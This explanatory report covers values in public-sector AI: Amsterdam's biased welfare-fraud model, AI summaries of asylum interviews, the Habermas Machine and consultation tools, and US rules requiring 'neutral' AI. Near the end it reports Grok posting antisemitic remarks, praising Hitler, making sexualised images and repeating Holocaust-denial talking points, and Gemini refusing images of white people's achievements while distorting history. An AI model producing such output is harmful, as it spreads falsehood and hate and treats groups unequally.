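Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. That is slightly overstated, since in the last case the system flags honest applicants in both groups at the same rate and its flags are equally reliable for both. To achieve this, the city lets more of group A's wrongful applications through, which a taxpayer or a member of group B might well call unfair.

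A mathematician can tell the city which combinations are impossible, but not which row to equalise. An honest applicant cares about the last row. Someone who has been flagged, and wants investigators to start with an open mind, may care more about how often flags are wrong. People in group A may object to the city investigating their community twice as often, whatever the reason. The city has to decide which of these complaints to leave unanswered.

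### The live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot in the spring and summer of 2023. Caseworkers had been flagging around 7% of people, which would have been about 110 of these applications. Smart Check flagged more, although its purpose was to flag fewer. Lighthouse Reports found that it was barely better than caseworkers at identifying cases that deserved investigation. Because the model replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, the comparison is with their earlier record.

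Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, and the training data make this likely. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation. By the formula given earlier, a cut-off of 0.56 treats a false positive as slightly worse than a missed case, but only if the scores are true probabilities. If half of the training cases but only 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and the two sets were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9%. A cut-off there would treat a missed case as roughly ten times as bad as a false positive. The city had set out to spare innocent people, but its choice of cut-off may have given priority to avoiding missed cases instead.

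A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have fixed the new biases. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the biases in the first test. It also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city hadn't checked for.

The account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable to the model. It reports that Smart Check appeared to do better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it published its data and code, and the city itself ran the tests. But "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean that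 it wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. A longer pilot could have settled the question, but it would have required investigating more innocent people.

De Koning said that the city couldn't "definitely" say the system wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, refused, and in late November 2023 he told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He had been willing to continue only if it was certain that the system would not discriminate unintentionally. He later said it would have been very hard for him to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The council agreed with his decision the following April. The city roughly estimated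 that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Requiring certainty was itself a value judgement about who should bear the risk of error, and no test on a sample could have met the requirement. But unlike the choice of cut-off, this judgement was made in public by an alderman who answers to an elected council.

### The childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam's politicians had good reason to be nervous after a national scandal that emerged in 2019. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

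A policy briefing by Amnesty International (2023) describes the tax authority's discriminatory algorithm as one of the causes. The software helped officials choose whom to investigate, but government policy set the consequences, and the tax authority could demand back an entire year's benefit over a small mistake. Fixing the algorithm would have dealt with only part of the injustice, because the harsh rules would still have ruined families of every background. Milder rules would have left far fewer families ruined, although the biased selection would still have led to unfair checks.

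Smart Check mostly avoided this combination. It screened people before they received money, so a mistake was less likely to leave them with a large debt. But the city didn't control all of the policy around it. A spokesperson said that the national welfare system "creates distrust" and obliges municipalities to punish people.

### Caseworkers have values too

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to screening by caseworkers, which it already knew was biased. While training the model, the team had tested the caseworkers' screening and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, finds the decision difficult because returning to this biased process was also a choice. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people. The city promised a report on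 human bias in its welfare process but has put it off several times.

A caseworker who distrusts single mothers doesn't write this down and may not be aware of it. Nobody can look up the cut-off a caseworker uses, and a colleague probably uses a different one. Smart Check's 15 inputs and its cut-off were written down, and the team could change them and measure the result. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

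But outsiders can inspect a written system only if the authority that owns it lets them. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports recounts that other agencies had resisted similar requests for months or even years. Amsterdam, then confident that its system was fair, handed over its documents and models at once. Data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them and sent back totals. That arrangement could work elsewhere, though it requires trusting the authority to report the results honestly.

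Most authorities have done much less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of systems that governments use. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that secrecy leaves people powerless to challenge such systems. Even public information can mislead. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still says that it treats almost all groups more equally than the old process and judges applications better than staff do.

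A biased model applies the same bias to every applicant in the city, whereas a prejudiced caseworker affects only one caseload, and a colleague may have the opposite bias. The uniformity makes the model's bias easier to detect, but also more harmful until someone detects it.

A city can audit its caseworkers whether or not it uses a model. Amsterdam's most useful discovery may have been the bias in its own staff's decisions, and it needed only the test to find that. It could have dropped Smart Check and kept testing its caseworkers.

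### What benefit recipients think

Other people might not have shared the Participation Council's objections. For *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain to find out how claimants and others see AI in welfare. In two of the three studies, participants rated their preference between a public servant and a faster AI program that wrongly rejected more applications, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

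On average, American participants would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and British participants would accept 5 points more. Claimants were less willing than others to let AI decide, by 5.9 points on the scale in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. British participants still slightly preferred a public servant to an AI program that was just as fast and accurate, with an average score of 45.4.

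These gaps between claimants and others are modest, but non-claimants also misjudge claimants' views, which is more troubling for policymakers. American non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points. In Britain the error was 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid participants for accurate guesses. There was no credible evidence that knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits, made people guess better. British claimants' guesses about everyone else were accurate on average. For officials, imagining what claimants want is therefore a poor substitute for asking them.

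In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave slightly less weight to accuracy than other participants did, and about half as much weight to speed. Governments often promote AI in welfare as a way to shorten waiting times, but shorter waits seem to matter less to claimants than officials might suppose.

Telling British participants that claimants could appeal to a human made no significant difference to their preferences. An appeal can still correct a wrong decision, even if it doesn't make anyone like the system more. The surveys were about hypothetical AI programs that rejected applications, whereas Smart Check only chose whom to investigate. People might be more tolerant of that, though those who have been investigated might be less tolerant.

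The British study asked about Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes. In November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions. Amsterdam gave the same assurance, but it did not cover the choice of whom to investigate.

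### A language model in asylum cases

Some public bodies now use language models to prepare the material that officials read. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, has two such tools for asylum claims. One searches policy documents, and all asylum caseworkers received it in July 2025. The other, introduced in April 2026, summarises the transcript of an asylum interview for the official who decides the claim. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to documents obtained by the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group and discussed in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026).

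The Home Office checked 203 summaries, and 45 of them (about 22%) failed. A failed summary doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision, because the official can still consult the transcript. But summaries are meant to save officials from reading everything, and an official in a hurry is unlikely to notice a missing detail.

A summary leaves out most of the interview, and what stays in depends on OpenAI's training of the model and the Home Office's instructions to it, rather than on a single cut-off that people could argue about. If an applicant gives two slightly different dates for an arrest, the summary might report a contradiction, mention that the applicant was upset when giving the second date, or leave the dates out. Each version could be accurate, but each would give the official a different impression of whether to believe the applicant.

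Outsiders can't easily examine these choices. The Home Office has not published its prompt, its equality assessments or the form it uses to mark summaries, so outsiders can't tell what it counts as a failure. Neither tool appears in the British government's register of algorithms. *UK Home Office Scrutinized For AI Use in Asylum Cases* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the ministry faces a possible investigation after research by the Open Rights Group.

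Asylum seekers may correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office doesn't tell them about the summary or let them see it. Showing it to them before the official decides would be a simple safeguard, since they are most likely to notice what is missing.

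## AI in public consultation and deliberation

Officials also rely on summaries when they consult the public. Some British government consultations receive more than 100,000 responses, far more than a minister could read. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents discuss a policy, need someone to write down what the group concluded. Developers now offer language models to summarize consultation responses and write up assemblies' conclusions. The way these models group and word people's opinions affects what the government hears.

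### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind named its Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they debated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. Group members never talked to each other directly. A round on one question took about 15 minutes:

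1. Each participant privately writes 10 to 200 words on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements based on these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, judging by what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners.
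5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and the same rule selects one.
6. The participants criticise that statement, the system writes revised versions, and the participants rank those.

DeepMind trained the first model on statements that earlier groups had rated highly, and the second on earlier participants' rankings.

The researchers compared the machine with people by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator, with a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

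The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a three–two split scores 20 points. After the discussions, agreement had risen by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't rise among people who only read each other's opinions, so the mediation seems to have mattered. But in an exploratory analysis, there was a similar shift when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than who writes the statement.

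Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Since many language models lean left by default, the machine might have pushed people in that direction. The researchers found no significant link between the lean of its statements and the changes in opinion, though they could have missed a small effect. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%, which a simple push to the left wouldn't explain.

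These 2023 experiments used models that are now old. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), suggests how the method could work for 1,000 residents. The machine would first look for common ground at 100 virtual tables of ten, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. The researchers say this still needs testing in real settings.

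The time people spend reading and writing also limits how many can take part in a deliberation. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to remove this limit by having AI agents write and rank statements on behalf of their users. This would let more people participate, but they would have less reason to think about anyone else's arguments, which is much of the point of deliberation.

### Agreement as a goal

DeepMind's main value choice was to train the machine to maximise endorsement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a different prompt could make the machine highlight disagreements instead. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that even Habermas didn't think deliberation should be organised around consensus.

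Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. A statement such as "we agree on X but not on Y" would meet much of the objection. But the machine favors such a statement only if participants rate it above one that leaves Y out.

The choice of participants matters too. People over 65 were underrepresented among those whose responses trained the models. The follow-up paper also warns that the second model may misjudge the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. Their simulated votes would then be wrong, and the drafts they would have liked might be eliminated before they could rank the final few statements themselves.

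### Two voting rules, two winners

Suppose a council asks 100 residents about traffic on the high street, and a model drafts three statements. Statement A would ban cars at all times, B would ban them at weekends, and C would allow cars but widen the pavements.

| Group | People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of the town centre | 52 | A | B | C |
| Residents of the suburbs | 30 | B | C | A |
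| Shopkeepers | 18 | C | B | A |

The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs, and a statement that beats each of the others always wins. Statement A, the complete ban, beats both B and C by 52 to 48. The council would therefore report that residents want a complete ban, although 48 of the 100 like it least.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) call the Schulze method "inherently majoritarian" and propose giving minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group could block a statement if the share of drafts that all its members prefer to that statement is greater than the share of people outside the group.

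The suburban residents and shopkeepers together make up 48% of the voters. They can block A because they all prefer the other two of the three drafts to it, and that share of the drafts (67%) is larger than the share of voters outside their group (52%). The town-centre residents, who make up the other 52%, can block C in the same way. They can't block B, because they prefer only one of the three drafts (33%) to it, which is less than the 48% of voters outside their group. B wins because it is the only draft that no group can block.

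The first rule gives a narrow majority exactly what it wants, and the second produces a compromise that everyone ranks first or second. A council could defend either, but it should choose before seeing which statement each would select.

The veto also gives power to whoever controls the drafts. Suppose the model adds a fourth statement that repeats A in clumsier words, and everyone ranks it just below A without changing their views on traffic. The suburban residents and shopkeepers now prefer only half of the drafts to A, short of the 52% they need for a veto. The town-centre residents prefer half of the drafts to B, which is more than the 48% they need, so they can block B, and A wins.

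DeepMind chose the Schulze method because adding exact copies of a statement doesn't affect its result. Chooi and colleagues respond with an example in which a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, the Schulze method selects it, whereas a proportional veto lets the minority block it. They acknowledge that voters must find the source of the statements acceptable.

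In DeepMind's experiments, minorities influenced the group statements. They made up 29% of their groups on average, and the researchers estimated that their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Chooi and colleagues object that this is only an average, and that a minority needs a guarantee in its own group's discussion.

### Sorting consultation responses

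The British government's Consult software does a more limited job than the Habermas Machine. It sorts written responses to public consultations, of which the government runs about 500 to 600 a year. It first suggests a list of themes for each question. The policy team edits and approves the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes. Officials see how often each theme came up and can read the original responses.

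Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports how Consult, an AI tool that assigns themes to responses, performed on a consultation about reforming health and disability benefits. The Incubator is the government team that built Consult. In the main test, reviewers checked 70,738 responses and left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of them. In a separate test, two reviewers chose identical themes for 65% of 17,000 responses. The team also used a score that gives credit for partial matches. If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 0.8. The average score was 0.816 between Consult and one reviewer, and 0.710 between two reviewers.

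The team concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process, but the comparison was biased in Consult's favour. Reviewers saw the themes it had assigned before deciding whether to change them, so reviewers in a hurry would tend to accept them. Even careful reviewers would differ more from each other than from Consult, because they all started from its themes. If two reviewers each changed 27% of its assignments at random and never made the same change, each would match Consult 73% of the time but match the other only about 53% of the time. A fairer test would have reviewers assign themes without seeing Consult's.

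Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult more often missed a theme than assigned one that didn't belong. On average, these corrections moved a theme by only half a place in the ranking of the most common themes. But the team left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, so this test can't show whether Consult handles rare concerns well. The results for disabled people were more reassuring, since reviewers marked about 4.4% of responses as not fitting any listed theme whether or not the respondent reported a disability.

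The list of themes is also a value choice, and the department whose policy is being discussed approves it. Suppose that 400 people say benefit offices need more staff, 300 others say a reform is unfair, and another 250 say it is unworkable. If officials keep the themes separate, staffing is the most common theme. If they combine the last two as "opposition to the reform", that theme comes first with 550. The ranking can change in this way even if the software assigns every response correctly.

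Think Digital Partners (2025), a technology news site, reports that the government used Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, which informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a government page archived in September 2026, says that Consult could significantly reduce the estimated £20 million a year spent on analysing consultations. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* evaluates a similar tool, which the department uses with human oversight.

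### Whether summaries drop minority views

Consult keeps every response available, but a written summary has to leave most of them out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models represent people's opinions in summaries. For each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected opinions from 1,000 Americans and asked whether they thought their view differed from most people's. Each model then summarised the opinions. Another model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

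All 18 models represented people who said they held minority opinions less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to identify unusual opinions, regardless of how people described their own views, and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result. The scoring model's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern.

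It is harder to say how large a gap would be fair. If 30 of 1,000 people make the same unusual point, a proportional 200-word summary would give it only six words. An official looking for the public's main concerns might accept this, but someone checking whether a policy would harm a small group would want the point explained in full.

A system can publish a few of the opinions people wrote instead of writing one summary. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares ways of choosing them. One standard it examines protects any large enough group that shares an opinion. If a city publishes five opinions from 100 people, then in any group of 20 or more who all approve of the same opinion, at least one person must approve of something the city publishes. This is a weak guarantee, since the rest of the group may approve of nothing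 on the list. No method did best on every democratic criterion, so an organiser still has to decide whether representation, diversity or consensus matters most.

### Wider participation and false consensus

The strongest argument for these tools is that consulting people properly is slow and expensive. Tessler, Evans and colleagues give the example of American rules for allocating donated kidneys. After several rounds of public consultation, officials adopted rules that doctors and patient groups widely praised, but the process took 20 years. AI could shorten the paperwork and let a small council run consultations it couldn't otherwise afford. DSIT's *Consult*, a record published by Britain's technology ministry, also argues that automated sorting frees analysts to study the responses in more depth, though managers could equally well use the time saved to cut the number of analysts.

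Making consultation responses cheaper to analyse does not bring in people who never respond. If mostly homeowners answer a housing consultation, the council will learn mainly what homeowners think, even if software sorts the answers perfectly.

Critics worry that AI tools for deliberation hide conflict. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes an argument by Oleart and Palomo Hernández that treating democracy's problems as technical ones takes the politics out of them. Even *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which supports these tools, warns against premature consensus and says that models must represent minorities faithfully.

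In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Habermas Machine wins agreement by being vague, using its statements from groups that had started out divided. They had language models play people with different views, and measured each statement's vagueness by how much these simulated people disagreed about what it would allow. Participants in the original experiment were less likely to agree strongly with the vaguer statements, and more likely to agree slightly or be neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness therefore seems to have weakened support without winning over opponents, although simulated readers are an imperfect substitute for real ones.

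A more serious risk is that officials will overstate the agreement. In DeepMind's main experiments, participants said in a third of rounds that their own original opinion expressed their current view better than the final group statement. They might have thought the statement was a reasonable compromise, but a minister who quoted it as "what the public thinks" would be misrepresenting them. Publishing the vote counts, the losing statements and a short dissent written by the minority would make this harder.

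People may also behave differently when the result matters. DeepMind's participants were not deciding any policy, so they had little reason to lie. Landlords who know that a group statement will influence rent rules might exaggerate their opposition so that the compromise moves closer to their view. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that the machine relies on people being sincere, and that some may learn to manipulate it with repeated use.

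## Governments that require AI to be neutral or to hold set values

The United States government has a policy of buying only ideologically neutral language models. China requires chatbots that serve its public to uphold the state's official values. The European Union doesn't set values for AI systems, but it has extra requirements for systems meant to influence votes.

### The American order

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells the heads of US federal agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge when reliable information is missing or contradictory.

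The second principle, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate their answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end ..."

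The order covers only what the government buys. It says the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

### What the wording allows

The ban on encoding judgements depends on what the developer intended and what the user can find out, not on whether the answers favour anyone. The table applies the ban to some invented cases.

| Case | Result under the ban |
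|---|---|
| A developer secretly trains a model to favour one party's tax plans | Fails |
| A developer does the same but explains it where users can easily see it | Probably passes |
| A user asks for a speech against immigration and gets one | Passes |
| A model leans left because of its training text, and nobody intended this | Passes |
| A developer finds such a lean in testing and releases the model anyway | Unclear |
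| An agency adds a hidden system prompt that praises the president's policies | Probably not covered, because the ban is on developers |

An official could try to fail more of these models under the broader demand for "neutral, nonpartisan tools", which the order doesn't define. But the same sentence forbids models to "manipulate" responses, which suggests the rule is aimed at deliberate bias. The order also tells the White House's budget office to let vendors meet the second principle by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results.

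This wording has a practical advantage, because a strict test of effects might have left agencies with almost nothing to buy. All 20 chat models in Rozado's study leaned left. The drawback is that an unplanned lean influences readers as much as a planned one. Disclosure may not help much, since people in Fisher, Feng and colleagues' experiment moved towards a slanted model's side even when they recognised the bias.

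The truth-seeking principle applies to a model's answers, so a model that gives a made-up crime statistic violates it, whatever the developer intended. Many complaints about political bias are complaints about accuracy, and the order addresses those more directly than it addresses slant in what a model emphasises.

### From the order to the contracts

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued it as memo M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. The memo repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

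The memo sets a minimum that agencies must request from every vendor of a language model:

- the policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, often called a "card"
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

None of these has to include a test of political slant. An agency can ask for enhanced disclosures, which the memo suggests particularly for public-facing models. These include system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests, such as those using matched prompts on political topics. An agency can also ask what the developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, including those of American states and foreign countries.

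These disclosures go to the agency, but the order's exception depends on what the end user can see. If a developer shows its system prompt to a contracting officer in confidence, the clerk or citizen using the system does not learn what it says.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Where practicable, they must add new terms to existing contracts before using an option to extend them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, but the order has no expiry date. On 8 May, the Department of Energy (2026) sent its contracting officers a letter about the principles.

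The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, had more trouble turning the principles into contract terms. It published two drafts before settling on a final clause.

| Document | Names DEI | Bans encoding partisan or ideological judgements | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, unless prompted or accessible | Agencies buy only models that follow the principles |
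| M-26-04, December 2025 | No | Yes, unless prompted or accessible | Agencies write the principles into contracts |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | Yes, with no exception | "Commercial efforts" to comply |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | No | Yes | Contractors "ensure" compliance |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | No | No | "Reasonable efforts" at factual answers |

Unlike the order, the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), did not let a developer excuse a deliberate slant by disclosing it. It also barred models from refusing government requests because of their developers' own policies, but the June draft dropped that rule. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) write in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that neutrality was the one area where the June draft was tougher than the March draft. The June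 draft listed the places where a contractor might introduce ideology, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions with accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. But the government may still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time.

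GSA's clause goes further than the order in one way, although it looks like a retreat from policing ideology. Its test for unsolicited content covers what the model writes, regardless of why. If a developer announces that its model favours free trade, the announcement may be enough to comply with the order, but a government tester applying GSA's clause could still mark down a paragraph praising free trade because the user hadn't asked for it.

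Will (2026) notes in *‘Hallelujah’* that the clause no longer lists the "unbiased AI principles", but the government can still ask contractors for documents and testing methods tied to them. GSA can't repeal a presidential order, so agencies that use its contracts still have to follow the original order.

The Pentagon has kept the principles in full. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo dated 20 October 2026, the day after GSA's clause took effect. The memo requires compliance and supplies contract templates that each part of the department can adapt. The same developer may therefore promise the Pentagon a neutral model but a civilian agency only reasonable efforts to provide factual answers.

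### The case for the rules

A government owes equal treatment to citizens of every party, so it has good reason not to use a model that favours one party. An official who relies on such a model may pass its slant on to thousands of people without noticing.

The order gives three examples of the AI behavior it is meant to prevent. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes, Vikings and America's founders, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A third answered that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

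The order doesn't name the models, but the first example matches Google's Gemini in February 2024. Google paused the image feature and explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for cases where a range was plainly wrong. This is good evidence for the order's basic claim, because a developer pursued a social aim and the result was false pictures of history. The second example is a failure of equal treatment that a paired test would catch. The third is weaker evidence because it concerns a far-fetched moral question rather than a fact that a federal agency might need.

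Two of the three examples are about images, but the order defines a language model by its ability to write. Under M-26-04, agencies should extend the rules to image tools where practicable.

The rules also give buyers information that they would struggle to get on their own. An election office that builds a chatbot on a commercial model would benefit from seeing the developer's system prompt and its results on paired political questions. Because a developer can satisfy much of the order by disclosing information, the government doesn't have to decide what a perfectly balanced answer would be.

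### Naming one ideology

The most obvious objection to the order is that a rule against ideology should not single out one side's ideology. The order calls DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and gives no example from the right. Its description of DEI includes the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, as well as discrimination and the distortion of facts.

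This can bring the two principles into conflict. If a user asks why Black Americans have less wealth on average than white Americans, a truthful answer has to cover research on past discrimination in housing and lending, and some of that research uses the term "systemic racism". A nervous developer might train its model to leave that research out, which would make the answer less complete even though the rule requires truthfulness.

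A defender can point out that the ban covers dogmas of every kind, because "such as" only introduces an example. M-26-04, the June draft and the final clause all leave out DEI, which suggests that officials saw the difficulty. But the order still names DEI, and the Pentagon describes its memo as directly supporting the order. DEI is the only example vendors have of what an official will look for.

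Even without DEI, the principles use vague terms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, joined three other groups in asking GSA to remove the principles. EPIC (2026) says the June draft invoked "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" without explaining how developers should achieve or measure them. Since the government could apply its own tests, an administration could push developers to adjust their models to fit its politics.

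Many vendors sell models that other companies trained, and industry complained that vendors can't promise neutrality in models they don't control. A coalition of contractors quoted in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) said such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

The "reasonable efforts" wording addresses much of this complaint. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the principles, and told Will that the change reflected how unworkable the principles were.

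### Who does the testing

Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects instead that the rules are too easy on vendors. She argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that M-26-04 relies on developers' own tests and doesn't say how detailed their documents must be. She also calls the weak terms for existing contracts a "massive loophole", since most of the big developers had already signed.

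She also objects that users' complaints go to the vendor, which has an interest in ignoring them. M-26-04 partly addresses this by requiring agencies to set up their own process for reporting outputs that violate the principles. But that process is for agency staff, so someone who gets a slanted answer from a public chatbot may still have only the vendor to complain to.

GSA's right to run its own tests means it doesn't have to rely on vendors to grade themselves. But the March draft said that the government didn't have to disclose its questions or methods, so a vendor that fails can't show that the test was unfair. BSA, which represents software companies, asked for widely available tests instead. However, a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass.

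Schools and licensing bodies face the same difficulty and usually publish the marking rules but keep the next set of questions secret. GSA could likewise publish a definition of "unsolicited ideological content", release each round's questions only after the round ends, and have Democrats and Republicans separately mark a sample of the answers. If the two groups disagreed about whether a model had failed, the government would have poor grounds for suspending it.

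### Grok in federal use

Grok became the first prominent test of whether the government would apply the order to a model whose owner was close to the president. Elon Musk owned its developer, xAI, and had marketed Grok as an "anti-woke" assistant, according to Lawfare. Two weeks before Trump signed the order, Grok's account on X had posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler.

On 28 August 2025, more than 30 groups wrote to the budget office asking it to keep Grok out of federal agencies. Most of them opposed many of Trump's policies (Axios, 2025), but they based their case on his own order. In September, GSA nevertheless agreed to offer Grok to every agency for $0.42 each until March 2027. Public Citizen, which organised the letter, wrote again in October (*Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI*, 2025) and a third time in February 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised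 images of women and children.

The letters rely heavily on Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. When a senator confronted him with examples of Grok's antisemitism, he replied that they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate". Public Citizen goes too far in treating this as an official admission that Grok violates the order. Kratsios was talking about the examples, and didn't say that the version on sale to agencies had failed. He told another senator that a model would violate the order "if" it wasn't truth-seeking or accurate.

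The order's text also supports the critics' complaint about neutrality less than they suggest. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, so it could argue that any political judgement in them is accessible to users. The company also says it didn't intend the posts about Hitler. The critics have a stronger complaint about truth-seeking, because Hickok cites answers that repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points, which are false whatever xAI intended.

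Posts on X don't prove how Grok behaves in a government office, where it may have different instructions. In Alali and colleagues' tests, a small Grok model took the same side as competing models on most questions. The government could settle the matter by testing the version it buys and publishing the results. Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026) asked the budget office to say whether anyone had evaluated Grok under the order.

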